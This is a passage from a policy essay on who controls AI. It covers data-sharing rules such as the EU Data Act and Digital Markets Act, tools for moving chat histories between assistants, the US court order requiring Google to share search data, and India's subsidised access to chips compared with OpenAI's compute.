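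Companies that build on shared data can still fail. Fi, an Indian start-up, let customers share combined records of their bank accounts, loans, insurance and pension savings with any AI assistant they chose. CRN India's *Fi Money Debuts MCP Server to Power AI-Driven Personal Finance Experiences* calls this the first consumer link of its kind for personal finance. Fi had reported more than 3.5 million customers and raised about 169 million dollars. It has since ended its banking service and sent customers to the app of its partner, Federal Bank, an established bank, according to The Paypers. One failure proves little, and Fi may have closed the service for reasons unrelated to AI.

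### Keeping the largest platforms out

EU law deals with the risk to competition by limiting who may receive shared data. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars, tractors and household appliances. A farmer can tell a tractor maker to send the machine's data to a repair company or software firm of her choice. Under Article 5(3), that recipient cannot be a "gatekeeper", a very large platform designated by the Commission under the Digital Markets Act. A gatekeeper may not pay or otherwise encourage her to hand over the data, and it may not accept a copy she obtained under the Act. Another article bars the repair company from passing the data on to a gatekeeper.

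The financial data law that the Commission proposed in June 2023 would extend data sharing from payment accounts to savings, investments, loans, pensions and some insurance. The original proposal would have let any authorised company receive the records. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that negotiators were moving towards excluding gatekeepers, with Germany's support. The EU's existing payment rules do not exclude them.

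Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act requires the same platforms, as gatekeepers, to give users, and any company those users authorise, free access to the data the users have provided or generated on the platforms' designated services. Access must be continuous and in real time, which is a far stronger duty than the GDPR's.

The Data Act's exclusion of gatekeepers probably protects small makers of repair or farming software from a platform that could offer the same service free, but it has much less effect on who controls AI. By May 2024 the Commission had designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A European could therefore send OpenAI her Google search history under the Digital Markets Act and her car's data under the Data Act, while Google could not receive OpenAI's or the carmaker's records on the same terms.

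Gatekeepers can also buy device data from manufacturers by agreement. The exclusion applies to companies a gatekeeper controls, so it may not cover a developer in which Microsoft, Amazon or Google holds a minority stake. If the purpose is to stop data from strengthening the position of the leading AI developers, the Commission needs an exclusion list drawn up with them in mind.

### Taking a chat history elsewhere

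People can already move some of the data an assistant has stored about them, though mostly by hand. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their past conversations. Anthropic's import tool gives new users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which lists its saved details about them, and they copy the list into Claude. Google added similar tools to Gemini in March 2026, including one for uploading old chats.

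This is a little better than Lam and Liu assumed in their model of portability, where customers could take their raw data but none of the conclusions a company had drawn from it. A remembered summary is a set of conclusions, but it contains only what the old assistant writes down when asked, and the user cannot check that it is complete. The general improvements the old company made by training on her chats and millions of others stay in its model.

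Continuous transfer is rarer. The Digital Markets Act would require it for any chatbot the Commission designated, but the Commission's first list of 22 services, in September 2023, included no chatbots.

When a customer moves their chat history to a new AI company, the company can clearly use it to serve that customer. Training on it is harder to justify, because the old assistant wrote part of the text, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. So moving chats today mainly makes it easier for individual customers to switch assistants.

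### The American order against Google

A court can order a company to share data about many users at once. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered the company to share parts of its search index, the catalogue of web pages it has collected, and some data on how users interact with results. The order excludes advertising data. Recipients must qualify as competitors and meet security standards, but nobody asks individual searchers for consent.

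Patterns across many people's searches are much more useful for improving a general product than one borrower's bank statements. But the EU's version of search data sharing rules out training general-purpose AI models on the data.

OpenAI was one of the companies most interested in the data. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified at the remedies trial in April 2025 that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search technology, that Google had refused, and that access would help OpenAI build a better product. A remedy meant to weaken one dominant company could therefore strengthen a leading AI developer. That might still help competition in search by giving Google a rival able to challenge it, but it would not spread AI capability very widely.

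The order remains in dispute. In July 2026 the government and the states asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October Google asked the court to throw out the ruling, arguing that competing on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides wanted a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They also disagree in the trial court about how to carry out the order, and Google says the enforcers' proposals go beyond what Mehta intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

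Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that judges in two cases ruled that Google had broken the law but then let it keep its competitive advantages. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side in both cases. The complaint still has some merit here, because a rival that receives Google's data does not also get its chips, data centres or paid default-search deal with Apple.

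### Public chips against private ones

Some governments try to widen access to compute directly. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about 1.1 billion dollars) over five years. It pays part of the cost when start-ups and researchers rent chips from private data centres. By the end of 2025 the pool had about 38,000 chips, at an average subsidised price of around 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour. In February 2026 the government announced another 20,000 chips.

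The table compares public programmes with OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It counts every public chip as one H100, which overstates the capacity of the weaker chips in India's mix and slightly understates that of newer chips elsewhere.

| Programme | Chips | Share of OpenAI's stock |
|---|---|---|
| India's allocation to the start-up Sarvam AI, 2025 | 4,096 | 0.2% |
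| Isambard-AI, the UK's public supercomputer | 5,448 | 0.3% |
| India's whole pool, end of 2025 | 38,000 | 2.2% |
| India's pool with the 20,000 extra | 58,000 | 3.4% |
| One EU "gigafactory", as the Commission described it in February 2025 | About 100,000 | 6% |

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all 38,000 of India's chips worked on one model, each running at 40% of an H100's top speed, they would need a little over a year to do that many operations. OpenAI's stock of chips would need less than nine days at the same speed. Neither would devote every chip to one run, but the ratio between the two times would be the same if each used half.

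India's five-year budget would cover about ten days of Anthropic's computing bill at its rate for July to September 2026.

Subsidised chips can still be very useful for training smaller models. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, used for six months at the same speed, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or a twentieth of the number used to train Grok 4. In February 2026 the company released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, aimed at Indian languages. Shared data and public compute complement each other for a developer like this, because recordings of people speaking Indian languages are scarce and a few thousand chips are enough to train on them.

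Regulators can also improve access to compute without buying any. From 12 January 2027, the Data Act, as adopted, bans cloud companies from charging customers for switching to a competitor. A start-up with large datasets in one company's cloud could then move to wherever chips are cheapest. The rule should lower prices where there is spare capacity, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips when they are scarce.

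### If data became the scarce input again

This could happen if useful public text ran out, model-written text proved a poor replacement, and chip production caught up with demand. Developers with the most compute would then have the greatest shortage of data, as in the upper half of the first table. In that example, an extra unit of data is worth 1.15 units of output to the large developer and 0.17 to the small one, so the large one could pay nearly seven times as much for it.

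A hospital that sold its data to the highest bidder would therefore usually sell to a frontier developer. If the contract were exclusive, many other developers that could have used the data would be unable to. Open access on equal terms would be better for small developers, who would at least gain something, but the leaders' advantage in output would still grow.

Policymakers would have two main ways to change this. They could exclude the largest developers, as the Data Act excludes gatekeepers, and accept that the most capable models would be worse at medicine or at Indian languages than they could have been. Or they could let data holders charge the largest developers more and share the money with patients or speakers, which would change who profits from AI but do little to change who controls it. Privacy budgets would make the choice harder, because they limit how much the data can be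 used and some developers would have to go without it.

Chat histories would matter more than bank statements. If 10 million people each moved 1 million tokens of chat history to a new assistant and agreed to let it train on them, the developer would gain 10 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the estimated size of a recent leading model's training set. The text would also be full of corrections and second attempts. A right to move chats continuously would then do for AI developers roughly what the account aggregators were meant to do for lenders. But a newcomer would have to attract those people before it had their data, and companies that already run popular apps are best placed to do that.
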